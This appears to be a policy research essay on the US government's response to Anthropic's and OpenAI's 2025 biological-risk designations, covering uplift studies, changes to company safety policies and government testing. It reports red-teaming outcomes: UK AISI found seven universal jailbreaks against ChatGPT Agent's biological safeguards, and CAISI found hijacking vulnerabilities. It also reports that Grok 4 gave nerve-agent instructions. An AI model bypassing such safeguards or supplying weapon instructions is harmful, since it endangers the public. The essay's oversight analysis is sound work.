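Some people in government were discussing the same problem. On 12 June, between the two designations, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, met in Washington with more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the federation's summary of the discussion, warns policymakers against assuming that impressive answers mean real-world ability or that today's obstacles will last. The government participants it identifies came from two congressional offices and the national commission on biotechnology, so the meeting is not evidence of what the White House or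 the agencies thought.

### Later trials with models from mid-2025

The larger trial that Anthropic mentioned appears to be the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic said it was supporting such a study. The research group Active Site ran the trial in a laboratory from 26 June to 22 August 2025, so it was under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent.

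Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials and included keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off. Opus 4 and o3 were available from the start, but the published list of models does not include ChatGPT Agent.

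Four of the people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

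This is the best direct evidence on whether models of that generation helped novices in a laboratory, and it favors the skeptics. But it cannot rule out a useful amount of help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

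After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that language models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The top of that range is slightly below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic was scoring written plans, but it suggests that the average novice got less help in the laboratory than the planning trial had implied. The researchers warned against treating their result as a worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make the work harder for an attacker, but they had only eight weeks and varied greatly in how much they used the models.

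The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the trial's result with predictions and asks what such results would mean for public safety. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. After they learned the result and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. So a good experiment can reduce disagreement on this subject, but nobody in government could have relied on this one in 2025, because Active Site did not publish its findings until February 2026.

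Another study from the same month found that language models helped much more with computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to finish. Access to language models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Almost 90 percent of the novices with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but this is weak evidence about the ASL-3 protections because only 11 percent of participants used Opus 4.

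The two studies are compatible, because models from mid-2025 could supply a great deal of knowledge that novices could not easily use at a laboratory bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That gap may not last, though. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that o4-mini, an OpenAI model already available in mid-2025, wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. Such robots could do some of the manual work that Active Site's novices failed at.

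Novices may also be the wrong people to test. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. OpenAI's seven experts had said something similar about graduate students. If that is right, a test showing little benefit to novices is only partly reassuring.

Developers have not resolved the measurement problem since May 2025, so a government waiting for conclusive evidence from them would still not have it. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection was still using a small planning trial with no laboratory work to help assess a new model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial's result was not statistically significant and describes laboratory trials for more capable models as at an early stage.

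### Whether uncertainty justified silence

The evidence in 2025 was too weak for an official to declare either system dangerous, and the later laboratory trial makes that restraint look better. But the evidence was strong enough to justify questions. Officials could have asked Anthropic how it arrived at the 2.8-times figure and how confident it was that Opus 4 was below it. They could have asked OpenAI whether it had run its quizzes with the safeguards off. Officials could have put these questions in a short public letter, and answering them would not have required revealing how to make a weapon.

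Uncertainty also made the government's own view more valuable, because the public had more need of a second opinion when the companies' results were unclear. Ho and Berg pointed out that companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find, and suggested that people might trust outside testers such as CAISI more. Anthropic wrote that governments know things about attackers' plans and intentions that it does not.

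The risk of discouraging disclosure is a better argument for silence than the weakness of the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed more than most of their competitors. In June 2025, Ho and Berg could find no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. If the government had publicly questioned only the companies that had issued warnings, other developers might have learned to keep quiet. The government could have avoided this by asking every American developer the same questions, or by asking in private. The public record does not rule out private questions, but if officials asked them, they took the evidence seriously enough to pursue it.

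None of the 2025 official statements described above cites weak evidence as a reason for not responding. Kratsios came closest when he complained about biologists questioning models. His complaint describes the expert interviews reasonably well but leaves out Anthropic's controlled trial and OpenAI's quizzes. Unless an official was more explicit elsewhere, the explanation that the government did not respond because the evidence was too uncertain is an inference from the state of the evidence.

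The behavior of Anthropic's critics in the White House counts somewhat against the idea that officials found the evidence too uncertain to call for a response. When Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering in October, he could have pointed out that Opus 4 had scored below Anthropic's own limit and that every participant in the trial had made critical failures. He may have thought such details did not belong in a general attack, but it is at least as likely that nobody in his position had studied the tests closely enough to find them weak.

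## Whether silence meant acceptance of company self-governance

A government that preferred light regulation may have stayed quiet because officials thought the companies had already done what was needed. Anthropic and OpenAI had looked for biological risks, failed to rule them out and added safeguards at their own expense.

The idea that silence meant acceptance of company self-governance is an inference, and no official seems to have given that reason. The people who praised or described the companies' conduct in 2025 did not claim that the government had approved it. The inference fits the administration's general attitude, since Lutnick had announced CAISI's voluntary agreements and attacked regulation in the same statement.

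### The case that the voluntary system worked

Both companies wrote their rules before they had a model that might need the stricter protections. When such a model arrived, they applied those protections without waiting for conclusive evidence, and they moved faster than a regulator could have. Anthropic decided and acted between one model launch and the next. The Commerce Department had needed more than ten months to turn a presidential order on AI into a proposed rule, and only for collecting information from companies.

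Other companies also adopted the practice. In a post about a later rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version in 2023. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons work. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, count 11 other companies with such frameworks.

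Anthropic's protections have also lasted, so an official who trusted the company in 2025 to keep its biological safeguards would have been right. In May 2025 Anthropic applied automated filters only to its most capable model and called the step provisional. In model summaries from October 2026, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to someone with a basic technical background. It therefore runs such filters on that model too.

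The nearest thing to a public defense of the arrangement came from outside government, in Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Teran praised OpenAI for choosing the High designation without definitive evidence and recommended its approach to other developers, but also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how OpenAI would vet the researchers to whom it gave freer access. Teran wanted this level of care to become standard across the industry and warned that there is often little time to set up strong governance of a new technology. The article supports what OpenAI did but leaves open whether the government should have relied on it.

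The journalist Lovely (2025) described the same system with more alarm in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Lovely wrote that companies like Anthropic were "essentially regulating themselves in public view" and risked only their reputations if they broke their own policies.

### What the law required in mid-2025

No federal statute appears to have required developers to report that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or required agencies to respond to such a report. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the federal approach as largely voluntary and suggested that Congress might consider whether to require testing of some models before release. California and New York now have laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither was in force when the companies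 made their designations.

The closest thing to a federal reporting duty had ended four months before Anthropic released Opus 4. It came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require companies developing very large models to report regularly on their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, companies also had to report any results on whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for people outside governments, which was almost exactly the question Anthropic and OpenAI were answering in 2025.

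The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It is unclear whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent would have reached the higher threshold. In September 2024 the department proposed making the duty permanent, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The department seems never to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

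The revocation explains why neither company had to report to Commerce, but it explains much less about the government's silence. Biden's order required companies to inform the government but did not require the government to reply. If it had still been in force, Anthropic could have sent in its results on Opus 4 and Commerce could have received them without commenting. The revocation also left the Defense Production Act in place, so Trump's officials could have tried to use the same law to demand the companies' test data. They needed no special legal power to ask for the data or comment on it.

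The government's silence also had no legal effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to release their models. The federal testers who saw the models early had no power to approve or forbid a release. In some other fields, an agency's silence does have legal effect. For example, a company can normally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after sending its plans to the Food and Drug Administration unless the agency objects.

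### When silence counts as consent

Under an old legal maxim, a person who stays silent seems to consent if he ought to have spoken and was able to. American courts similarly treat a person's silence as an admission only if he heard and understood the statement, was free to answer, and would naturally have objected if he disagreed.

The government certainly knew about the designations, since its testers had early access to both models. It is harder to say whether the news reached the people who could speak for the administration. A government laboratory's knowledge of the designations does not by itself mean that the government consented to company self-governance.

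Senior officials also had good occasions to speak, such as the AI Action Plan and the direct question to Kratsios about biological risk.

The last condition is the difficult one, because most officials had no obvious reason to object. An official who disliked regulation was unlikely to complain that a private company had put filters on its own product, and so was one who had never thought about the matter. The silence could therefore reflect either approval or indifference.

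Officials who thought the models were too dangerous to release had a strong reason to speak, so the silence is some evidence that top officials were not seriously alarmed. Officials who thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger also had a reason to speak. The White House accused the company of fear-mongering in October 2025, so at least one senior official did not accept Anthropic's account of AI's risks, though he may not have objected to the filters.

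Acceptance could also mean either that the government judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's protections adequate and regarded them as the standard for a responsible developer, or that it left every company to decide for itself. In the first case, the government would have a reason to speak if another developer did less than Anthropic and OpenAI.

### xAI's release of Grok 4

Such a case arose in July 2025, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without any safety information, according to the newsletter Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. People who tested it afterwards found that it would give detailed instructions for making the nerve agents tabun and VX. These are chemical weapons, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds also cover.

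Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, publicly called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless and a break with the industry's best practices. Both worked for xAI's rivals and had a commercial interest in criticizing it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, though it had not published the results. The model gave instructions, but that does not prove they were correct or that a novice could have followed them. Still, outsiders had far less information about this model than about Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent.

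No federal official is known to have asked xAI to publish its tests or match the other companies' safeguards, though a closer search of that summer's statements might find such a request, and a private one would not appear in the public record. The Defense Department did, however, award contracts worth $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the week of ChatGPT Agent's release, Transformer reported.

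The contracts do not show that the department approved of how xAI had released Grok 4. Officials had probably been negotiating them for months, and the terms may include undisclosed safety conditions. But the administration understood that the government can ask for things as a customer that it cannot ask for as a regulator without a statute. The same issue of the newsletter reported that the White House was preparing an order to make federal contractors' AI models politically neutral. If officials had regarded ASL-3 or OpenAI's High safeguards as a standard worth keeping, the contracts gave them an easy way to ask xAI to meet it.

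The government's own testing arrangements were just as uneven, and companies could decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to their major new models before and after release, but did not cover every leading developer or provide for publishing the results.

The silence could still have meant acceptance if self-governance lets each company set its own level of caution, since xAI's choice would then need no more comment than Anthropic's. But that would make the designations irrelevant, because the government would have been equally quiet if Anthropic had released Opus 4 under its ordinary ASL-2 protections. The evidence supports this weaker claim, that officials left the decision to the companies, much better than the claim that they looked at what Anthropic and OpenAI had done and found it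 good enough.

### How Anthropic changed its own rules

The companies were free to change any rules the government may have accepted in May 2025. Anthropic changed its own on 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4. Its ASL-3 security standard had until then excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to "sophisticated insiders". It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to the systems that process the model's weights, or who can request temporary access.

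Anthropic explained that the danger behind its biological threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. Anthropic (2026) calls the revision minor in its log of policy versions.

The explanation is reasonable for novices with harmful intent, who are much more likely to try a jailbreak than to recruit an engineer. It is weaker for a thief who publishes the weights, because a single theft would then give everyone a model without safeguards. The policy also does not specify how many employees have the access it describes. The timing raised the question of whether Anthropic could have met the older standard on the day of the release. No public evidence shows that it could not, but outsiders had no way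 to check, and no agency was responsible for checking.

Anthropic had dropped an older promise a few weeks earlier. Lovely reported that the company's first policy had committed it to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of that level, by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that any change had to go through the board of directors in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. The company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic decided in March 2025 to stop promising to define the next level's tests in advance, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels and the promise added needless complexity.

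The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Under earlier versions, if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place, even temporarily, it was to withdraw the model and pause training of equally capable ones until its security was good enough. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It does promise to delay a highly capable model in certain cases, for example if it has a clear lead over every rival and cannot yet make a strong argument that the model is safe.

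Anthropic's main reason was that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that no single company could provide the strongest protections against theft by governments, which would probably require help from national security agencies.

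Williams and Freund describe a further problem with the old design. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. The same weakness affects any arrangement in which a company both judges the danger and pays for the remedy. To its credit, Anthropic declared ASL-3 anyway, though the protections it required turned out to be affordable.

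Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, points out in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments, but concedes that the policy had been easy to mistake for a binding one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Williams and Freund were at first dismayed by the loss of the commitment to pause, but came to prefer honesty to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. They also value the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, but note that the company still largely assesses itself.

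Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025 and February 2026 did not remove the safeguards against biological misuse. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, commits the company to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But it dropped the promise to notify a US government entity when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and Anthropic could do so without the government's permission.

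Anthropic did not regard government silence as a sign that its system was working. In its account of the rewrite, Anthropic says it had hoped to use the evidence it gathered when a threshold was crossed to persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen. It blames a political climate that favored competitiveness and growth, and its own results, which were too ambiguous to make a strong case to others. Version 3.0 says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

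## Whether the matter was handled through government testers and security agencies

The government may have kept quiet because its specialists were already dealing with both systems in private. People who test models for dangerous abilities handle material that could help an attacker, and security agencies seldom comment on threats they are still assessing. More documents support this explanation than the others. Federal testers examined Opus 4 before its release, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, and were still testing Claude for biological risk in November 2025. The documents contain much less evidence about whether any policymaker learned of the testers' findings.

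### The agreements behind the tests

The companies shared their models under agreements signed before the Trump administration took office. In August 2024, nearly nine months before the release of Opus 4, the US AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with each company. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive their major new models before and after release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks and, with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements.

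Two months later, the White House made such testing part of national security policy. The order, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), went to the heads of the defense, energy and intelligence agencies, among others. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that the institute was to arrange voluntary testing before release, with biosecurity as one of the subjects.

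The order also gave the institute and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security 210 days to plan classified evaluations of whether advanced models could help create deliberate biological threats, according to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2024). They were to share the plan with the president's national security adviser. By coincidence, the deadline fell on 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Opus 4. It is unclear whether the agencies finished the plan or whether Trump's officials kept the order.

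The plan was to include precautions against anyone mistaking the tests for work on new weapons. The risk of that mistake gives agencies a reason to be discreet, whatever the results are. The United States has promised under the Biological Weapons Convention not to develop biological weapons, so if it publishes how well a model can help design one, it may have to explain why it ran the tests.

The companies went on sharing their models after Trump took office. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026), the testing body's core work, including tests for biological and chemical weapons risks, changed little when it became CAISI. But CAISI still had no permanent basis in law in May 2026, so it depended on developers' cooperation and the administration's support.

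### What Anthropic gave the testers

The two governments' institutes each independently assessed Opus 4 before its release, covering CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the model's ability to act on its own. Anthropic also promised them a "minimally redacted" copy of its internal capabilities report, which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer used to choose the safety level. The report included scores from every version of the model that Anthropic had tested during training, and a separate team at the company had reviewed and criticized it.

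Anthropic left some CBRN limits and results out of its public system card because they were sensitive, but it said it gave its complete assessment to the outside bodies that tested the model before release. Federal testers could therefore probably see more than outside critics such as Ho and Berg. An official who wanted to know the basis for Anthropic's 2.8-times uplift limit might only have needed to ask a colleague at the Commerce Department. But Anthropic wrote in May that the institutes "will" receive the capabilities report, so they may not have had it when the model went on sale.

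Sending the report may also have fulfilled Anthropic's promise to notify a US government entity, since the institute was an obvious recipient. Government scientists also contributed their own evidence. Anthropic did not run its own chemical weapons tests on Opus 4 and drew on the two institutes' analysis of chemical risks.

The testers also tried to defeat the new protections. In September, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that both bodies had tested several versions of its classifiers before release, on models including Opus 4. These filters were the main defense against misuse among the ASL-3 protections Anthropic had announced. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses.

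Anthropic gave the testers unprotected versions of its models, documents on how the safeguards worked, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The two sides were in touch daily during critical phases. The testers found weaknesses both before and after release, and one was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the gap. They also pointed out where Anthropic might need more evidence for its account of how attackers would use a model. That feedback is the closest thing to a government opinion on Anthropic's reasoning that has become public. Anthropic is the source for it, and did not separate the American findings from the British ones.

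CAISI's biological work continued after the summer. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that CAISI had spent at least two or three days within one week questioning Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether it could suggest accurate laboratory procedures and original ideas for biological weapons. This was part of the testing for ASL-4, which concerns help to experts and state programs. Anthropic summarized another outside expert's findings from two days of similar questioning, but gave none from CAISI. It said only that tests by various third parties had shown some increase in risk, though not enough to require stronger protections.

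### What OpenAI gave the testers

OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI prototypes of ChatGPT Agent so they could look for ways around its biological safeguards, using questions OpenAI supplied. This was narrower than the testing of Opus 4. The ChatGPT Agent system card does not mention any government test of how much the agent could help a novice without its safeguards.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI, unlike real attackers, could read the company's internal policy on biological content and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. Its testing began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it apparently found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published in September, adds that the collaboration started in May and that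 the teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and it thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

These findings have no American counterpart. In the system card, OpenAI mentions CAISI only as a recipient of early access. In September, the company said that this access had helped CAISI understand how the product was built. It then described a different kind of project, in which CAISI looked for security weaknesses in the agent and found two. In some circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

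This work was useful for protecting users from hackers, but it did not address biological weapons. OpenAI also said that CAISI had been evaluating its models' abilities in chemistry and biology, among other fields, for more than a year. CAISI may therefore have tested ChatGPT Agent's knowledge of biology, but OpenAI did not say so.

The companies' September posts reassured some observers. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that some experts had questioned whether both governments were giving safety a lower priority, and that Vice President JD Vance had played down safety at international summits. The article takes the joint projects as a sign that some safety work was continuing.

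### OpenAI's summit and its work with Los Alamos

OpenAI also met with government scientists outside the testing agreements. Teran confirms that the biodefense summit OpenAI announced in June took place in July. Participants mainly discussed how OpenAI's models could help defend against biological threats, and gave some attention to reducing the dangers of dual-use research. Neither Teran nor OpenAI names the government researchers who attended.

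OpenAI's summit, held in the same month as the High designation, gave the company a good opportunity to explain its decision in private. But the researchers who attended didn't set the administration's policy, and they may have learned more about the models' uses than about the evidence of danger. OpenAI's stated aims for the summit included stronger partnerships with the US and allied governments and a better understanding of how AI could support biodefense, including new therapies.

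OpenAI had begun working earlier with Los Alamos National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory best known for nuclear weapons. In July 2024, the laboratory announced what it called a first-of-its-kind study with OpenAI of the biological abilities and risks of advanced models (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). Erick LeBrun, a scientist there, said that little work had been done on measuring such dangers. In its June 2025 warning, OpenAI said it had worked with the laboratory on AI's role in hands-on laboratory work, but gave no results. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios that the company wanted to expand its work with the national laboratories and the government in general.

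The relationship lasted. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, an OpenAI announcement from May 2026, lists both Los Alamos and CAISI among the organizations the company has worked with on biosecurity. It also offers government public health and biodefense bodies access to a specialized model, GPT-Rosalind. Federal scientists were becoming OpenAI's customers as well as its testers. The government could have had all of these contacts without forming a view on whether ChatGPT Agent was dangerous.

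### The nuclear tests as a precedent for secrecy

Anthropic's work with the Energy Department shows how private such testing can be. Since February 2024, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has been testing Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic does not publish the results. To protect nuclear secrets, NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance".

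The partnership still produced a classifier to identify nuclear misuse of Claude. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company was already running it on real conversations, with good early results. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* recommends the same kind of partnership for other areas of national security.

If federal agencies handled biology in this way, they would have tested Opus 4, told Anthropic roughly how it performed and told the public nothing. One remark in the system card for Opus 4.5 suggests that they do withhold some information. Anthropic admits there that it has a limited understanding of the attackers relevant to ASL-4, partly because of restrictions on access to information. Intelligence agencies presumably know more about state weapons programs than they can tell a company.

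But a great deal of dangerous biology is in published papers, whereas much of what a bomb designer needs to know is secret by law. When outside experts asked an unprotected version of ChatGPT Agent to help design new biological threats, they found it good at combining published literature but of little use beyond existing resources. The government also treated the two subjects differently in 2024. NNSA was already testing Claude on nuclear topics, with the results kept private, when the US AI Safety Institute published biology scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

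The government can acknowledge a test while keeping the results secret. Anthropic has openly described its partnership with NNSA. In May 2025, a federal official could have confirmed that government scientists had examined Opus 4 and declined to say more, which would have revealed less than Anthropic's own system card did.

### The missing American results

The table compares what became public about several rounds of government testing, starting with the 2024 tests of earlier models.

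| Subject of the tests | Government body | Findings made public |
|---|---|---|
| Biological abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Scores and comparisons with earlier models |
| Nuclear risks of Claude models, since February 2024 | NNSA | None |
| CBRN risks of Opus 4, 2025 | US AI Safety Institute and UK AISI | None |
| Classifiers on Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Weaknesses, without saying which body found them |
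| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | UK AISI | Seven universal jailbreaks, all patched |
| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | None |
| Security of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Two vulnerabilities, both fixed |
| Biological abilities of Opus 4.5, 2025 | CAISI | None |

CAISI may have considered biology too sensitive to discuss, or it may have done little biological work on ChatGPT Agent and had nothing to report. Its tests of Opus 4.5 make it unlikely that it had given up on biology altogether, but they came four months after ChatGPT Agent's release and involved a different company. The second explanation is quite plausible for ChatGPT Agent, since UK AISI had been working on the biological safeguards since May and the two bodies may have divided the work.

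The British results also weaken the argument that officials had to stay silent for safety. OpenAI could say how many universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found, and that it had patched them, without telling anyone how to make a weapon. In 2024 the British institute had been more cautious about publishing than its US counterpart. By the summer of 2025 the US institute was the more cautious one, at least for ChatGPT Agent, though findings about patched safeguards are safer to release than findings about what information a model can provide.

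CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models in 2025, including DeepSeek's, so it had no general rule of secrecy. But it had good reasons to treat American models differently. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without the company's cooperation. American developers lend CAISI their models voluntarily, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and they might stop if it published embarrassing results. The AI Action Plan had also encouraged publication only for the evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI's silence about Opus 4 could therefore reflect commercial confidentiality or politics as easily as national security.

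The lack of a public report on Opus 4 could also have been routine. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Only a small share seem to have led to public reports. If CAISI seldom publishes results for American models, the lack of a report is weak evidence that it was dealing with a special concern.

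The clearest evidence of classified testing comes from 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments. NIST said, more cautiously, that the agreements "support" such testing. In June 2025, however, Lutnick had described CAISI's job as leading unclassified evaluations. Security agencies may have been running their own secret biological tests when Anthropic released Opus 4, but CAISI's later agreements do not prove it.

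### Whether findings reached senior officials

CAISI is several steps away from the president and can test a model without a White House decision. For the government as a whole to have handled the matter privately, a senior official would have had to learn the results and make a choice, such as judging the safeguards sufficient or asking intelligence agencies to watch for certain kinds of misuse.

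Some arrangements did spread information beyond CAISI. NIST says evaluators from across the government may take part in its tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies. It says the agreements with developers ensure "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities". But the taskforce members are specialists, and NIST does not say which of their superiors read the findings. Biden's memorandum had provided a more direct route to senior officials by sending the plan for classified biological tests to the national security adviser, although the plan did not include results.

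The best evidence that test results reached senior people comes from SecureBio, whose staff had tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI and designed several of the tests that Anthropic used on Opus 4. In *SecureBio AI*, a review of the organization's 2025 work, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report giving a national security briefing on the abilities of advanced models, which they say helped bring the results to senior biosecurity decision-makers. They also briefed CAISI staff working on biological standards, spoke to officials concerned with export controls, and won a CAISI contract for biological research and development.

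So people who knew the evidence well did brief the government. However, Mueller and Donoughe do not say who attended the national security briefing, when it took place or which models it covered, and they mention neither designation. Organizations also tend to emphasize their influence in annual reviews. Their review adds that SecureBio's virology test, one of the tests Anthropic had used on Opus 4, came up repeatedly at a House committee hearing on AI and biology. That shows interest in Congress but is weak evidence about the executive branch.

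Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also showed in his remarks of 30 July that he knew something about the testing. He may have learned about it from a briefing or from reading, and could have understood the method without seeing the results for Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent.

The White House later took a political interest in CAISI. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, was its director for four days in 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Officials who distrusted Anthropic might have discounted a warning based on the company's tests, even if CAISI had passed one on.

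The companies, NIST and SecureBio describe technical work, but none describes a decision by a senior official about either designation. A dated memo from CAISI to Lutnick, or testimony from someone who briefed the national security adviser, would be much stronger evidence that the administration chose to deal with the risk in private. Without such evidence, the testers' work is equally consistent with a White House that never heard about the results, because CAISI could find a weakness, report it to Anthropic and check the fix without the attention of anyone above it.

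## Whether biological risk was neglected in favour of AI's opportunities

On 6 March 2025, eleven weeks before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote to the White House science office, OSTP, that its newest model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development". The White House therefore did not depend on federal testers to learn of Anthropic's concern.

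The claim that the government neglected this risk could mean that officials did not notice the warnings, that they noticed but thought the companies were exaggerating, or that they believed the danger was real but cared more about other aims, such as keeping American AI ahead of China's. A briefing can inform officials who missed the warnings, and better evidence might persuade those who doubted them, but neither would do much to change an official's priorities.

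### Anthropic's submission of March 2025

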